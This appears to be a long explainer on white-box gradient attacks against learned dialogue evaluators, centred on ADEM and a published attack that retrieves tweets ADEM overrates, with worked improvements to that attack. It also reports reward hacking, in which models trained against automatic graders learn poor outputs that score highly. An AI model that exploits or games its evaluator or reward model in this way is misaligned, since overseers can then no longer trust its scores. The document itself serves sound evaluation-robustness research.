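# White-box attacks on neural dialogue evaluators

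## What is a learned dialogue evaluator, and what does white-box access to it allow?

A learned dialogue evaluator is a neural network that takes a conversation and a reply to it, and scores the reply's quality. Chatbot developers use these networks as a cheap substitute for human raters. The score depends on the network's parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can calculate which replies the network will overrate or underrate. Using the parameters to find such replies is a white-box attack. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues carried out an early one in *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019). Their target was ADEM, the Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model, which Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues introduced in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017).

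Human raters remain the most reliable judges of a chatbot, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) mention in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that the same annotator may score differently depending on mood. A developer comparing fifty versions of a system cannot have a panel of people rate each one.

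### Why counting shared words fails

The older automatic method compares the chatbot's reply (the candidate response) with a person's reply (the reference response) to the same conversation so far (the context). The most widely used comparison was BLEU, a measure from machine translation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of word sequences in the candidate response that also appear in the reference response. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score for short candidates. If the two responses have no words in common, the score is zero.

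This design is sensible for translation, because a sentence has only a few reasonable translations, but a message in a conversation can have good replies with very different wording. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, someone proposes going to see a movie. "Nah, let's do something active" and "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" are both good replies, but they share no words, so whichever one is the reference response, the other gets a BLEU score of 0. BLEU also does not take the context as an input. If the first speaker had instead asked whether the other person had heard of any good movies recently, only the second reply would make sense, but the score would still be 0.

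Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested how much this matters in practice by measuring the correlation between BLEU scores and human ratings. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no relation. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.34 on casual Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The Ubuntu result was not statistically distinguishable from zero in their sample. The correlation between the ratings of two randomly chosen groups of the human raters was about 0.95. When Lowe and colleagues repeated the Twitter comparison on 4,104 responses, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.05.

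Another method compares the meanings of the reply and the reference response instead of their words, using embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents a piece of text, and words that appear in similar contexts, such as "film" and "movie", get similar lists. Averaging the lists for the words of a reply gives a rough embedding of the whole reply, which a program can then compare with that of the reference response. Liu and colleagues tried three measures of this type and got correlations of 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter and nothing significant on Ubuntu. These results are not very surprising, because good replies can differ in meaning. Declining the cinema and praising the film are both good answers, but similarity to one can't be used to identify the other as good.

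### Learning the score from people

A learned evaluator scores responses with a trained neural network instead of a fixed formula. In the simplest version, people rate a few thousand candidate responses, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close to the ratings. Some evaluators, such as ADEM, take the context, the candidate response and a reference response as input. A reference-free evaluator takes only the context and the candidate response, so its users do not have to collect every good answer in advance, which would be impossible. More recently, researchers have also used LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to score or compare texts.

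Having many possible good answers still causes problems for evaluators. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, observed that large language models are fairly good at recognising bad replies but unreliable when several different replies are acceptable. Smaller networks trained for the task could handle the variety of good replies, but misleading replies fooled them more easily.

Researchers usually test an evaluator by correlating its scores with human ratings on conversations held back from training, using either the scores themselves (Pearson) or the rankings they imply (Spearman). Recent results vary widely. *ComPASS* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.66 between an LLM judge and the average of three human annotators on emotional-support dialogues, and *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high agreement on chatbots that adapt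 to a user's persona. *StoryMI* (2026), which deals with therapeutic dialogue, reports correlations close to zero for coherence, naturalness and empathy. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition for evaluators of whole conversations, in which the best average Spearman correlation over ten qualities was 0.17. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly, but they give little reason to assume that learned evaluators in general correlate with human judgment.

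Even a high correlation with human ratings would not show that an evaluator can withstand attacks. The correlation is an average over the replies researchers sampled, so an evaluator could match human ratings on all of them and still give top marks to a string of words that no sampled chatbot produced. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, formally distinguish ordinary risk, the expected error on naturally occurring inputs, from adversarial risk, the expected error when an attacker may replace each input with the worst one nearby. The replacement need not look like natural data. An evaluator's errors may also not cancel out across systems. In the 2025 competition, every automatic evaluator favoured the chatbot Mistral, which the human participants ranked much lower.

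### What the parameters give away

The tool that turns parameters into an attack is the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the input raises the score fastest. A toy case shows the idea. Imagine an evaluator that represents each candidate response by only two numbers, a and b, and computes

score = 3 + 0.5a − 0.2b

Raising a by 1 adds 0.5 to the score, and raising b by 1 subtracts 0.2, so the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). A reply with the embedding (1, 2) scores 3.1. Moving it along the gradient to (2, 1.6) raises the score to 3.68, and moving it the opposite way lowers the score. Most real evaluators use longer lists and more complicated functions, so the gradient changes from place to place and the attacker has to recompute it after every small step. Each step takes little computation. Training a network already uses a procedure called backpropagation to find how the error responds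 to each parameter, and, as Xu and colleagues explain, the same procedure can find how the output responds to a change in the input.

To run a white-box attack, the attacker needs the network's structure and parameters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical and says white-box attacks are worth studying mainly because they represent the worst case. That worst case is plausible for dialogue evaluators. Lowe and colleagues put ADEM's code and trained parameters online, as researchers generally must if they want others to adopt their metric. Withholding the parameters would not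 fully solve the problem, since a black-box attacker can estimate the slope from many queries, or run a white-box attack on a similar network and hope the result carries over.

An attacker can look for a bad reply that the evaluator overrates, such as a cheerful sentence unrelated to the conversation, or for a good reply that it underrates. The mathematics of the two searches differs only by a sign. Someone who wants to win something with a chatbot needs the first kind, while the second matters mostly to people who worry that an evaluator gives good answers low scores for being unusual.

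In both cases, a high score alone doesn't show that an attack worked, because the reply may simply be good. The attacker also needs a more reliable judgment of the reply's quality. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attacks reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses so that training can push the model toward high scores. It counts an attack as successful only if the reward model prefers one response while a more trusted judge prefers the other. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) extends much the same test to networks that rank documents in search, counting an attack as successful if an irrelevant or rejected text outscores a relevant or chosen one.

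### Getting back to real text

Gradient attacks first became famous on images, where they are very easy. An attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that the gradient indicates, and the result is still an image that looks the same as the original. In the best-known example, a classifier labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after changes too slight for anyone to notice. Since the picture still plainly shows a panda, the attacker knows the new label is wrong without having to ask anyone.

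Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie". In the toy evaluator the gradient led to the embedding (2, 1.6), but there may be no sentence with that embedding. The nearest real one might sit at (1.2, 1.1) and score only 3.38, so the attacker would lose half of the gain by converting the embedding back into text. *TIGER* (2026) describes the same obstacle in the recovery of private training text, where an attacker can optimise an image directly but has to map optimised text embeddings back to valid tokens, the words and word fragments from which language models build text. The attacker cannot try every reply either, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^44 different replies of ten tokens. Replacing even one word can also change what a reply means, so the attacker cannot assume that the right score is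 unchanged.

There are three main ways around the obstacle. Sai and colleagues search a database of existing sentences for those with embeddings closest to the one the gradient produced. HotFlip, a 2017 method that Xu and colleagues describe, uses the gradient to choose which letter in a text to replace, and with which other letter. The same technique also works on whole tokens. Bukharin and colleagues train a generator, a language model that writes candidate responses and learns from the resulting scores which ones fool the target.

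Each route restricts what the attacker can find. A database contains only text that somebody has already written, so the results are readable, but it may have no sentence near the best-scoring embeddings. Token swaps start from a given reply and tend to damage it visibly. A generator has the most freedom, and its output can be far from human language. The generator in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) found meaningless strings that outscored coherent answers, although random gibberish scored badly. A generator that learns from scores doesn't need the target's gradient, so a black-box attacker can use this route too.

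### Who would exploit an evaluator

The most obvious attacker is an entrant in a chatbot competition. Competitions have scored chatbots with learned evaluators; Mehri and colleagues mention a track of the ninth Dialogue System Technology Challenge that used two, USR and FED. If the evaluator is public, an entrant can download it and has white-box access. The entrant's chatbot must receive the context in order to reply, but organisers have good reason to keep the reference responses for the test conversations secret. If the evaluator uses a reference response, the entrant therefore has to guess it or look for replies that score well whatever the reference is. With a reference-free evaluator, the entrant can compute the exact score of every reply before submitting it. Limits on feedback do little to prevent this. The 2025 competition that Mendonça and colleagues ran, which was for evaluators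 rather than chatbots, allowed five submissions and hid the test leaderboard until the end. Rules like these hamper entrants who depend on the organisers for scores, but not those who have their own copy of the evaluator.

A researcher auditing an evaluator has much more to work with than a contestant: the parameters, the contexts, the reference responses and usually some human raters to confirm that the replies found are bad. Sai and colleagues worked under these conditions, and their attack takes both the context and the reference response as given. Such an audit may well exaggerate what a contestant could achieve, which is intended, because its purpose is to find out how badly the evaluator can fail.

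The remaining case involves no attacker. Developers can use an evaluator's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a chatbot more likely to produce whatever has earned high scores. This training usually uses only the evaluator's scores, not its parameters, but it collects a great many of them. If the evaluator requires a reference response, the training program has to supply one for each context. The chatbot never receives the reference, but every reward depends on it, so training will favour replies that do well against references in general. If the evaluator overrates some bad replies, the chatbot will tend to learn them even if nobody wants it to, a failure known as reward hacking. Mehri and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a chatbot trained against an automatic evaluator settled on poor replies that the evaluator rated highly. *Reward Under Attack* reports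 a starker case from mathematics, where a model trained to score well with an automatic grader of reasoning steps reached nearly perfect grades while solving fewer than 4% of the problems correctly.

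## How does ADEM compute a score, and how well did it match human ratings?

To score a candidate response, ADEM converts it, the context and the reference response into embeddings, shortens each embedding to 50 numbers, and combines the three in a formula. Lowe and colleagues fitted only the formula to human ratings. The embeddings come from a chatbot trained without ratings.

### From text to fifty numbers

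The embeddings come from recurrent neural networks, which read a text piece by piece and update a list of numbers at each step, so the final list depends on the whole text. ADEM stacks two of them. The lower network reads the words of one turn and outputs an embedding of that turn. The upper network reads the embeddings of the turns in order and outputs an embedding of the conversation. Liu and colleagues explain that when a single network reads all the turns as one long text, the latest turn far outweighs the earlier ones, and that adding the second network reduces this problem. The same encoder processes the candidate and reference responses separately. A candidate response therefore has the same embedding whatever the conversation, and is combined with the context only in the formula.

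Lowe and colleagues took this encoder from VHRED, a dialogue generator introduced in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2016). VHRED condenses the conversation into an embedding, adds a random component for variety, and writes the next turn word by word. Training VHRED requires only conversations, which are plentiful on Twitter, whereas ratings cost money. The training gives two contexts similar embeddings if similar replies tend to follow them. That should help in judging whether a reply is relevant, but the training doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones.

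Each embedding has 2,000 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most, and ADEM keeps the 50 most important, so each embedding is shortened to 50 numbers. After this the encoder stays frozen. Shortening the embeddings shrinks the formula's two square tables of adjustable numbers from 8 million entries in total to 5,000, which is still more than the number of rated responses.

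### The formula

ADEM's score is

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

The embeddings of the context, the reference response and the candidate response are c, r and r̂, and M and N are the two tables, or matrices. The first term multiplies c by M to get a new list of 50 numbers, then multiplies that list entry by entry with r̂ and adds up the products. It is large when r̂ points in the same direction as the new list. The second term does the same with r and N in place of c and M. The constants α and β shift and rescale the sum so that scores start out between 1 and 5.

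An example with two-number embeddings shows the arithmetic. Let c = (2, 1) and r = (1, 1), let M have the rows (1, −1) and (1, 0), let N have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and set α = −30 and β = 10. Then cᵀM = (3, −2) and rᵀN = (2, 0). For a candidate response with the embedding (1, 2), the first term is 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1 and the second is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, so the score is (−1 + 2 + 30) / 10 = 3.1. For any candidate (a, b), the score is 3 + 0.5a − 0.2b, which is the toy evaluator used earlier to explain gradients. Once the context and the reference response are fixed, ADEM's score is also a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers in the candidate's embedding, but with 50 numbers instead of two.

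Before training, M and N are identity matrices, which leave a list unchanged when they multiply it. The two terms then just measure how similar the candidate response is to the context and to the reference response. At that point ADEM's correlation with human ratings is about zero, so the pretrained embeddings alone are not enough to recognise a good reply. Training then adjusts M and N to minimise

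L = Σ (score − human rating)² + γ‖θ‖₂

where the sum runs over the rated responses and θ stands for all the entries of M and N. The last term penalises large entries, which discourages the formula from memorising individual ratings. Lowe and colleagues got the best results with γ = 0.075. Because the error is squared, one large miss costs more than several small ones, and they suspect that this is why ADEM rarely gives very high or very low scores.

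### The ratings

The ratings cover 4,104 responses to 1,026 Twitter conversations. The responses came from four sources: people, a neural generator called HRED (the predecessor of VHRED), and two retrieval systems that pick an existing tweet as the reply. Of the retrieval systems, TF-IDF looks for shared distinctive words and the Dual Encoder uses a neural network. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the human responses, and in a second round workers rated all the responses from 1 to 5. Lowe and colleagues removed raters who failed an attention check or hardly agreed with the others. Among the rest, the median agreement was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

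The raters gave each response a single score for overall quality. In trials, Lowe and colleagues had also asked how on-topic and how informative each response was, but the topic ratings mostly repeated the overall score (a correlation of 0.72), and raters agreed poorly about informativeness. They never asked about fluency because people had written the responses from three of the four sources, counting the retrieved tweets. Omitting fluency was reasonable for collecting ratings, but these sources gave ADEM few examples of bad grammar to learn from.

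The data also favored short responses. Crowdworkers tended to write the shortest replies they could, and raters preferred these to the machines' replies, so early versions of ADEM did well on the test data simply by giving short responses high scores. Lowe and colleagues tried to correct this by resampling the training data to give long responses more weight. They also checked whether ADEM gave higher scores to candidates close in length to the reference response, a known fault of BLEU, and found no significant effect. That check could not have detected a general preference for short replies.

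### Results on the test set

On 616 responses held back from training, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings, compared with 0.147 for the best word-overlap measure. ADEM also made some progress on the problem that motivated it, which was how to score good replies that share no words with the reference response. Raters gave 237 of the test responses a 4 or a 5. After Lowe and colleagues rescaled all the measures to the same average and spread as the human ratings, 146 of these responses scored below 2 on both of the word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE. ADEM scored 60 of those 146 above 4.

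ADEM also overrated some responses, even without an attacker. In one conversation about high-school flings and college relationships, the candidate response was "king james". The human rater gave it 1, and ADEM's rescaled score was 5. The reply "i'm going to the beach", to someone who said it was getting light and time to sleep, received the same two scores. Lowe and colleagues drew these examples at random from the responses that ADEM had badly overrated, and they suggested that the shortness of the replies might be causing the errors.

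They also trained two reduced versions. One used only the context and the candidate response, which makes it a reference-free evaluator, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.363. The other used only the reference response and the candidate response, and its correlation was 0.360. Either the context or the reference response is therefore enough, with the candidate response, for most of ADEM's performance. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line prediction accounts for. That share is about 13% for each reduced version and 19% for the full one. If the context and the reference response had contributed entirely separate information, the full version should have reached about 26%, so much of the information the two reduced versions use must be the same. Some of it may come from the candidate response alone, such as its length.

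### What a correlation of 0.44 is worth

ADEM's correlation of 0.436 with human ratings is very unlikely to be luck on a sample of 616, but it is weak for judging individual replies. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, ADEM would put two randomly chosen responses in the same order as the human ratings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predicting a rating from ADEM's score instead of always guessing the average reduces the typical error by only a tenth.

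Some of the shortfall is the raters' fault, since no evaluator can predict the random part of a rating. A developer could also put up with a weak evaluator if it saved some human work. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, calculated how much. In their method, people rate a random sample of a system's outputs while the automatic metric scores all of them. If the metric's average is higher on the sample than on the full set, the sample was probably a little too good, and the developer can adjust the human average downward. The result is unbiased even if the metric is poor. The number of ratings needed falls by a factor of

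(1 + k) / (1 − ρ² + k)

where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average of unlimited human ratings, and k is the variance due to disagreement between raters divided by the variance in actual quality. For a correlation r with single ratings, which already includes the raters' noise, this simplifies to 1 / (1 − r²). The share of ratings saved is then just r², or 19% for ADEM. A developer who would have bought 1,000 ratings could make do with about 810. In their own experiments on summaries and question answering, with word-overlap and embedding metrics, Chaganty and colleagues saved 7–13%.

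Even 19% is too optimistic for a developer testing a new chatbot, because the 0.436 correlation pools responses from four sources of very different quality, and ADEM had been trained on all four. Lowe and colleagues also trained ADEM with one source left out and tested it on responses from that source alone. The correlations were 0.196 for TF-IDF, 0.148 for HRED, 0.148 for humans and 0.027 for the Dual Encoder. Some of the drop is expected because responses from a single source vary less in quality, which by itself lowers a correlation. But a new chatbot is also a source ADEM was not trained on, and by the formula above the developer would save less than 4% of the ratings. Chaganty and colleagues also mention that, in their experience, learned metrics, a group in which they include ADEM, have trouble with systems they were not trained on.

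ADEM may have failed on the Dual Encoder because the two use similar scoring formulas. According to Liu and colleagues, the Dual Encoder scores possible replies with cᵀM r plus a constant, which is the same form as ADEM's context term, though with its own embeddings and its own M. It then returns the reply with the highest score. Its mistakes are thus bad replies that a formula much like ADEM's rates highly, which ADEM may therefore be poor at spotting. If so, the Dual Encoder was already doing something close to an attack on ADEM, though unintentionally.

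ADEM looked much better at ranking whole systems. Its average score for each source had a correlation of 0.954 with the average human rating. That figure is based on only four sources, one of them human, so it gives little evidence about whether ADEM could tell two similar chatbots apart. A metric that ranks existing systems correctly can still be a bad target for developers to optimise. Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE ranked question-answering systems well, although its correlation with human judgments of one system's individual answers was only 0.31. They also describe an earlier summarisation contest in which developers optimised for ROUGE until their systems scored as well as human summaries, while human evaluations hardly improved.

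### The first author's second thoughts

The ADEM paper won an outstanding paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in 2017. Two years later its first author, Ryan Lowe, published a frank critique of it on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers reassess their own work. By then a student had written to Lowe about a check on 84 responses, which the student had sorted into seven groups. ADEM's average scores were:

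| Group | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Relevant, short | 3.5 |
| Irrelevant, short | 3.5 |
| Ground truth | 3.1 |
| Relevant, long | 3.1 |
| General | 2.9 |
| Trash | 2.9 |
| Irrelevant, long | 2.7 |

Irrelevant short replies scored higher than the ground-truth replies. Relevance seems to have made some difference among long replies and none among short ones, but each group had about a dozen responses, so the smaller gaps could be chance. Lowe suspected that the "trash" scored so well because its words were not in ADEM's vocabulary, so the encoder received only placeholders for unknown words.

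Lowe also disclosed a result that the paper had left out. Before publication, the team had tried ADEM on the data from their earlier study of BLEU and found no correlation with human ratings. They had expected this for the technical Ubuntu chats but not for Twitter. The Twitter data consisted of five responses to each of 20 contexts, rated by computer science volunteers instead of crowdworkers, and the team attributed the result to such differences at the time. A hundred responses is a small sample, but if the true correlation were 0.44, a sample of that size would almost never show no correlation. Lowe now thinks the result "should have been a red flag".

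BLEU's correlation of 0.34 on that Twitter data was also unreliable. Each turn began with a marker showing who was speaking, and BLEU counted these markers as shared words. When Lowe and colleagues removed them, the correlation fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant.

Lowe also admitted to cherry-picking the examples in the paper's main table. The table showed two conversations in which ADEM's scores made sense and one in which they did not, and Lowe had looked for cases outside the range of 2 to 3, where most scores fell. Sai and colleagues had published their critique by then, and Lowe accepted it, concluding that ADEM is not very robust to fairly small changes in the data.

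Lowe blamed the small dataset and the crowdworkers' short replies. The second explanation seems stronger. In the original paper, training on half of the ratings gave a correlation of 0.391, and training on all of them gave 0.395. More ratings of the same kind would therefore probably not have helped much, though more varied responses might have. Lowe's highest priority for future work was a better dataset, ideally with several ratings for each response.

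In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, Lowe recounts that other researchers had tried ADEM on their own data and found that it did not work very well. As far as Lowe knew, nobody had ever used it to evaluate a dialogue system. In conversation, Lowe had started calling it a cool idea but adding, "I wouldn't actually use it to evaluate dialogue systems yet."

The ratings never became public. The university's ethics board required researchers to tell crowdworkers in advance that their data would be released, and the team forgot to. Outsiders could search the published evaluator for errors, but without the original ratings they could not retrain it to see which errors came from the data.

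## How does the gradient attack find a response that ADEM overrates?

Sai and colleagues used the gradient to calculate an embedding that ADEM would score close to 5, whether or not any text had that embedding. They then searched 470,000 real tweets for embeddings close to it and kept the tweet with the highest ADEM score. Human annotators thought most of the tweets chosen this way were bad replies, but ADEM scored them 0.87 higher on average than the good human replies they replaced.

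### From a target score to a tweet

The attacker starts with a conversation, its reference response and a copy of the evaluator. The conversations seem to come from a Microsoft Research collection of three-turn Twitter exchanges, which Sai and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper. The collection contains only exchanges whose final reply was rated at least 4 out of 5 on average by three crowdworkers.

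The attack uses a variant of backpropagation called guided backpropagation, which it runs from the score back to the embedding of the candidate response, stopping before the words. This produces a gradient with one entry for each number in the embedding. The attackers moved the embedding in the direction of the gradient until it scored between 4.6 and 4.9.

Sai and colleagues had no way to turn the new embedding back into text. VHRED, the source of ADEM's encoder, can write text, but it learned to write the next turn of a conversation, not to reproduce the turns it had read. So they settled for an existing text whose embedding was close to the new one. They mention that Zhao, Dua and Singh had solved a similar problem with an autoencoder, a network that learns to convert text into numbers and back.

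The texts came from a competition described in *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6* (Hori and Hori, 2017). Its entrants built chatbots that imitated companies' customer service agents on Twitter. Twitter did not let the organisers distribute the tweets, so they gave entrants a tool for downloading them. Sai and colleagues used the organisers' tweet IDs to collect 470,000 responses. These are about orders, apps and complaints, so few could be sensible replies to small talk. A tweet has the same embedding in every conversation, so an attacker can encode the responses once and reuse the embeddings in every attack.

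The attack searches the embeddings with *Annoy*, a program that Spotify uses to recommend music. Annoy picks two entries at random and splits the database according to which of the two each entry is closer to. It then splits each part in the same way until the groups are small. A search follows this tree of splits to the group where the target belongs and measures distances only there. This can miss a close neighbour just across a split, so Annoy builds several trees with different random splits and combines their search results.

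The attackers used Annoy to retrieve the target's 400 approximate nearest neighbours, scored each with ADEM, and kept the one with the highest score. They also scored all 470,000 tweets for each conversation to find the highest score possible with the database.

### How far the scores rose

| Replies | Mean ADEM score | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human replies | 2.75 | 0.34 | 1.44 | 4.19 |
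| Best of 400 neighbours | 3.62 | 0.29 | 3.24 | 4.30 |
| Best of all 470,000 tweets | 3.93 | 0.24 | 3.39 | 4.70 |

ADEM rarely gives a score as high as 3.62 out of 5. If the scores of the original replies follow a bell curve, only about 1 in 200 of them is that high. Even the least successful attack, at 3.24, scored higher than more than nine in ten of the originals. The original replies' scores also have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the reference responses in the paper's other experiments, so the replies are probably the same texts. In that case, ADEM gave 3.62 to customer service tweets but only 2.75 to replies identical to the reference response it was given.

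The search achieved about three quarters of the increase that the database allowed, but less than half of the increase needed to reach the target of 4.6 to 4.9. Most of the shortfall was unavoidable with this database, because its best tweet scored only 3.93 on average.

In one of the paper's examples, someone mentions getting over a cold. The original reply, which sympathised and hoped it would clear up soon, got 5 from the human and 2.9 from ADEM. The search found a tweet that began "sure, you can get an autographed one right here", followed by a link. This tweet got 1 from the human and 3.9 from ADEM. Another tweet, recommending an app for watching something while running, got 2.5 from the human and 3.79 from ADEM.

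In the second example, someone has two more years of high school left. The original reply called them a youngster and got a human score of 5 and an ADEM score of 2.4. Humans gave both "better safe than sorry!" and "that is what sundays are for!" a 1, but ADEM gave them 3.56 and 3.6.

In the printed conversation about the cold, both tweets begin with a speaker marker and the original reply does not, so the marker could account for some of the difference in score. It can't explain all of it, because in the high school example all three replies have the marker and the gap is larger.

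To check that the high-scoring tweets were bad, Sai and colleagues had in-house annotators rate the top tweet in 250 cases. The average rating was 1.9. Since the lowest possible rating is 1, at most 30% of the tweets can have received a 4 or 5, and the true share is probably much smaller. They also asked the annotators to rank ADEM's five highest-scoring tweets for each conversation, but the annotators mostly had no preference because so many of the tweets were bad.

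The human check is enough to establish the main result. People rated the original replies at least 4 on average and the tweets 1.9, while ADEM put them in the opposite order. (Different people gave the two sets of ratings, but that can't explain a difference of two points.) However, the check did not include randomly chosen tweets for comparison. Almost any tweet from a customer service database is a poor reply to someone with a cold, so the low ratings may be due more to the database than to the search. The tweets ADEM scored highly may even have been slightly better than the average tweet. Sai and colleagues also report only averages, not the attack's success rate (the share of conversations in which it reversed the correct order).

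### One direction for every reply

The attack is simpler than the use of guided backpropagation suggests. For a given context c and reference response r, ADEM's formula for a candidate response with the embedding r̂ can be rearranged as

score = a · r̂ − α/β, where a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀr)/β

Mᵀ and Nᵀ are M and N with their rows and columns swapped. The dot is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, so a holds the weight of each of the candidate's numbers and is the gradient. Sai and colleagues write the score in this form when they discuss why ADEM's scores are so close together, but they do not apply it to their attack.

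The candidate response does not appear in a, so the gradient is the same for every reply to a given conversation. The attacker therefore never has to recompute it, and one step is enough. To raise the score from s to t, the attacker adds

(t − s)/‖a‖² × a

to the embedding, where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions and M and N are identity matrices, as they are before ADEM's training. Let c = (1, 0), r = (0.5, 1), α = −3 and β = 1. Then a = (1.5, 1), and a candidate response with the embedding (x, y) scores 3 + 1.5x + y. A reply at (−0.1, −0.1) scores 2.75, the same as the average original reply. Since ‖a‖² = 3.25, a step of 2/3.25 × (1.5, 1), or about (0.92, 0.62), raises the score to 4.75 and moves the embedding to about (0.82, 0.52).

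Guided backpropagation produces exactly the same direction. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it to show which parts of a picture activate a given unit in an image network. It differs from ordinary backpropagation only at rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it is not. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a unit whose input was negative. The guided version also blocks any signal that is itself negative, which gives clearer pictures, but the result is no longer a true gradient.

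Guided and ordinary backpropagation differ only at rectified units. ADEM computes its score from the embedding using only multiplications and additions, so both methods give the same gradient. The step that shortens an embedding from 2,000 numbers to 50 is also linear, so this holds whichever version the attackers changed. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) notes that in networks that answer questions about images, the part that processes language usually has no rectified units either, so guided backpropagation gives true gradients there. For an evaluator with rectified units, ordinary backpropagation would be safer, because a step in a direction that isn't the gradient may not raise the score.

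ADEM's formula has no maximum. An embedding far enough along a would score 10 or 100, so the range of 4.6 to 4.9 only reflects where the attackers stopped. Embeddings of real text have limited lengths, though. If none is longer than R, the scores must lie between

−R‖a‖ − α/β and R‖a‖ − α/β

In the example, with R = 1, the score ranges from 1.20 to 4.80. It is highest at (0.83, 0.55), in the direction of a, and lowest at the opposite point, (−0.83, −0.55).

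An attack aimed at low scores works like the one aimed at high scores, but in reverse. Sai and colleagues mention that their method can do both, but they give no results for low scores. Those results would have been harder to interpret, because an unrelated tweet deserves a low score, and finding one that ADEM scores at 1.5 is no evidence of a fault. To show a fault, the attacker would need a database of good replies to that particular conversation, and hardly any conversation has more than a few on record.

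ADEM underrates some good replies even without an attack. Lowe and colleagues found that 42 of the 237 test responses that raters gave a 4 or a 5 had rescaled ADEM scores below 2. In one of these responses, the speaker thanked someone for a link and offered to see whether it worked. The rater gave the response a 5, and its rescaled ADEM score was 1.53.

Without the reference response, a contestant who knows the context can compute only the Mᵀc term of the gradient, not Nᵀr. In the example, this contestant would follow (1, 0) instead of (1.5, 1) and end up at the embedding (1, 0), which scores 4.5. That is close to the maximum of 4.80 only by luck. If the reference response had been (−1.5, 1), the same embedding would have scored 2.5.

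The contestant can do better by guessing an average reference response. The score is linear in the reference embedding, so a reply's average score over many possible references equals its score against their average embedding. Anyone with a large collection of human replies can estimate that average. Optimizing a reply against it gives the best expected score, though the reply may still score poorly in a particular conversation. Sai and colleagues always gave the attacker the reference response, so we can't tell from their results how well this would work on real tweets.

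### The nearest tweet is not the highest-scoring one

The tweet nearest to the target may not be the highest-scoring tweet in the database. Suppose the database in the example contains two tweets, with embeddings (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), and the target is the highest-scoring point, (0.83, 0.55). The tweet at (0.7, 0.3) is nearer to the target, at a distance of 0.29 compared with 0.46, but it scores lower, at 4.35 compared with 4.45.

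This happens because distance depends on differences in every direction, while the score depends only on how far an embedding extends along a. The tweet at (0.9, 0.1) is far from the target mainly because it is off to one side, which does not affect its score. With 50 numbers instead of two, 49 independent directions do not affect the score, so a tweet can be close to the target by matching it in most of them and still score badly.

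Shrivastava and Li (2014), in *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)*, explain when the two searches agree. The squared distance between a target q and an entry x is

‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 q · x

If all the entries have the same length, only the last term varies, so the nearest entry also has the highest dot product. Otherwise, the nearest-entry search penalises longer entries. In the example, the higher-scoring tweet's embedding has a length of 0.91 and the other's has a length of 0.76. Comparing angles instead of distances does not help, because the shorter embedding is also closer in angle to a.

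The attackers could have improved their search by choosing an impossible target farther out along a. As the target moves outward, the distance comparison depends increasingly on the dot product. At three times the original distance, the target in the example is (2.50, 1.66), with a score of 8.4. The tweet at (0.9, 0.1) is then slightly nearer, at a distance of 2.23 compared with 2.26. According to Spotify, current versions of Annoy can also search directly for high dot products instead of short distances.

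A still simpler solution is to compute the dot product of a with the embedding of every tweet in the database. Once the embeddings are stored, each tweet takes 50 multiplications, so all 470,000 take 23.5 million, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Lowe and colleagues needed 168 seconds on a graphics processor to score their 616 test responses, and at that speed, without stored embeddings, the database would take about 36 hours for each conversation. Nearly all of that time must go into encoding text, because the formula involves very little arithmetic.

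Approximate search programs exist because some databases are too large to check every entry, and because exact shortcuts work poorly on long lists of numbers. According to *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High Dimensional Data* (2016), exact methods rarely beat checking every entry once the lists have more than about 20 numbers. But an attacker does not need a shortcut to search 470,000 tweets. The exhaustive search that Sai and colleagues ran as a benchmark would have been a better attack, with an average score of 3.93 instead of 3.62.

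### Would random tweets have worked as well?

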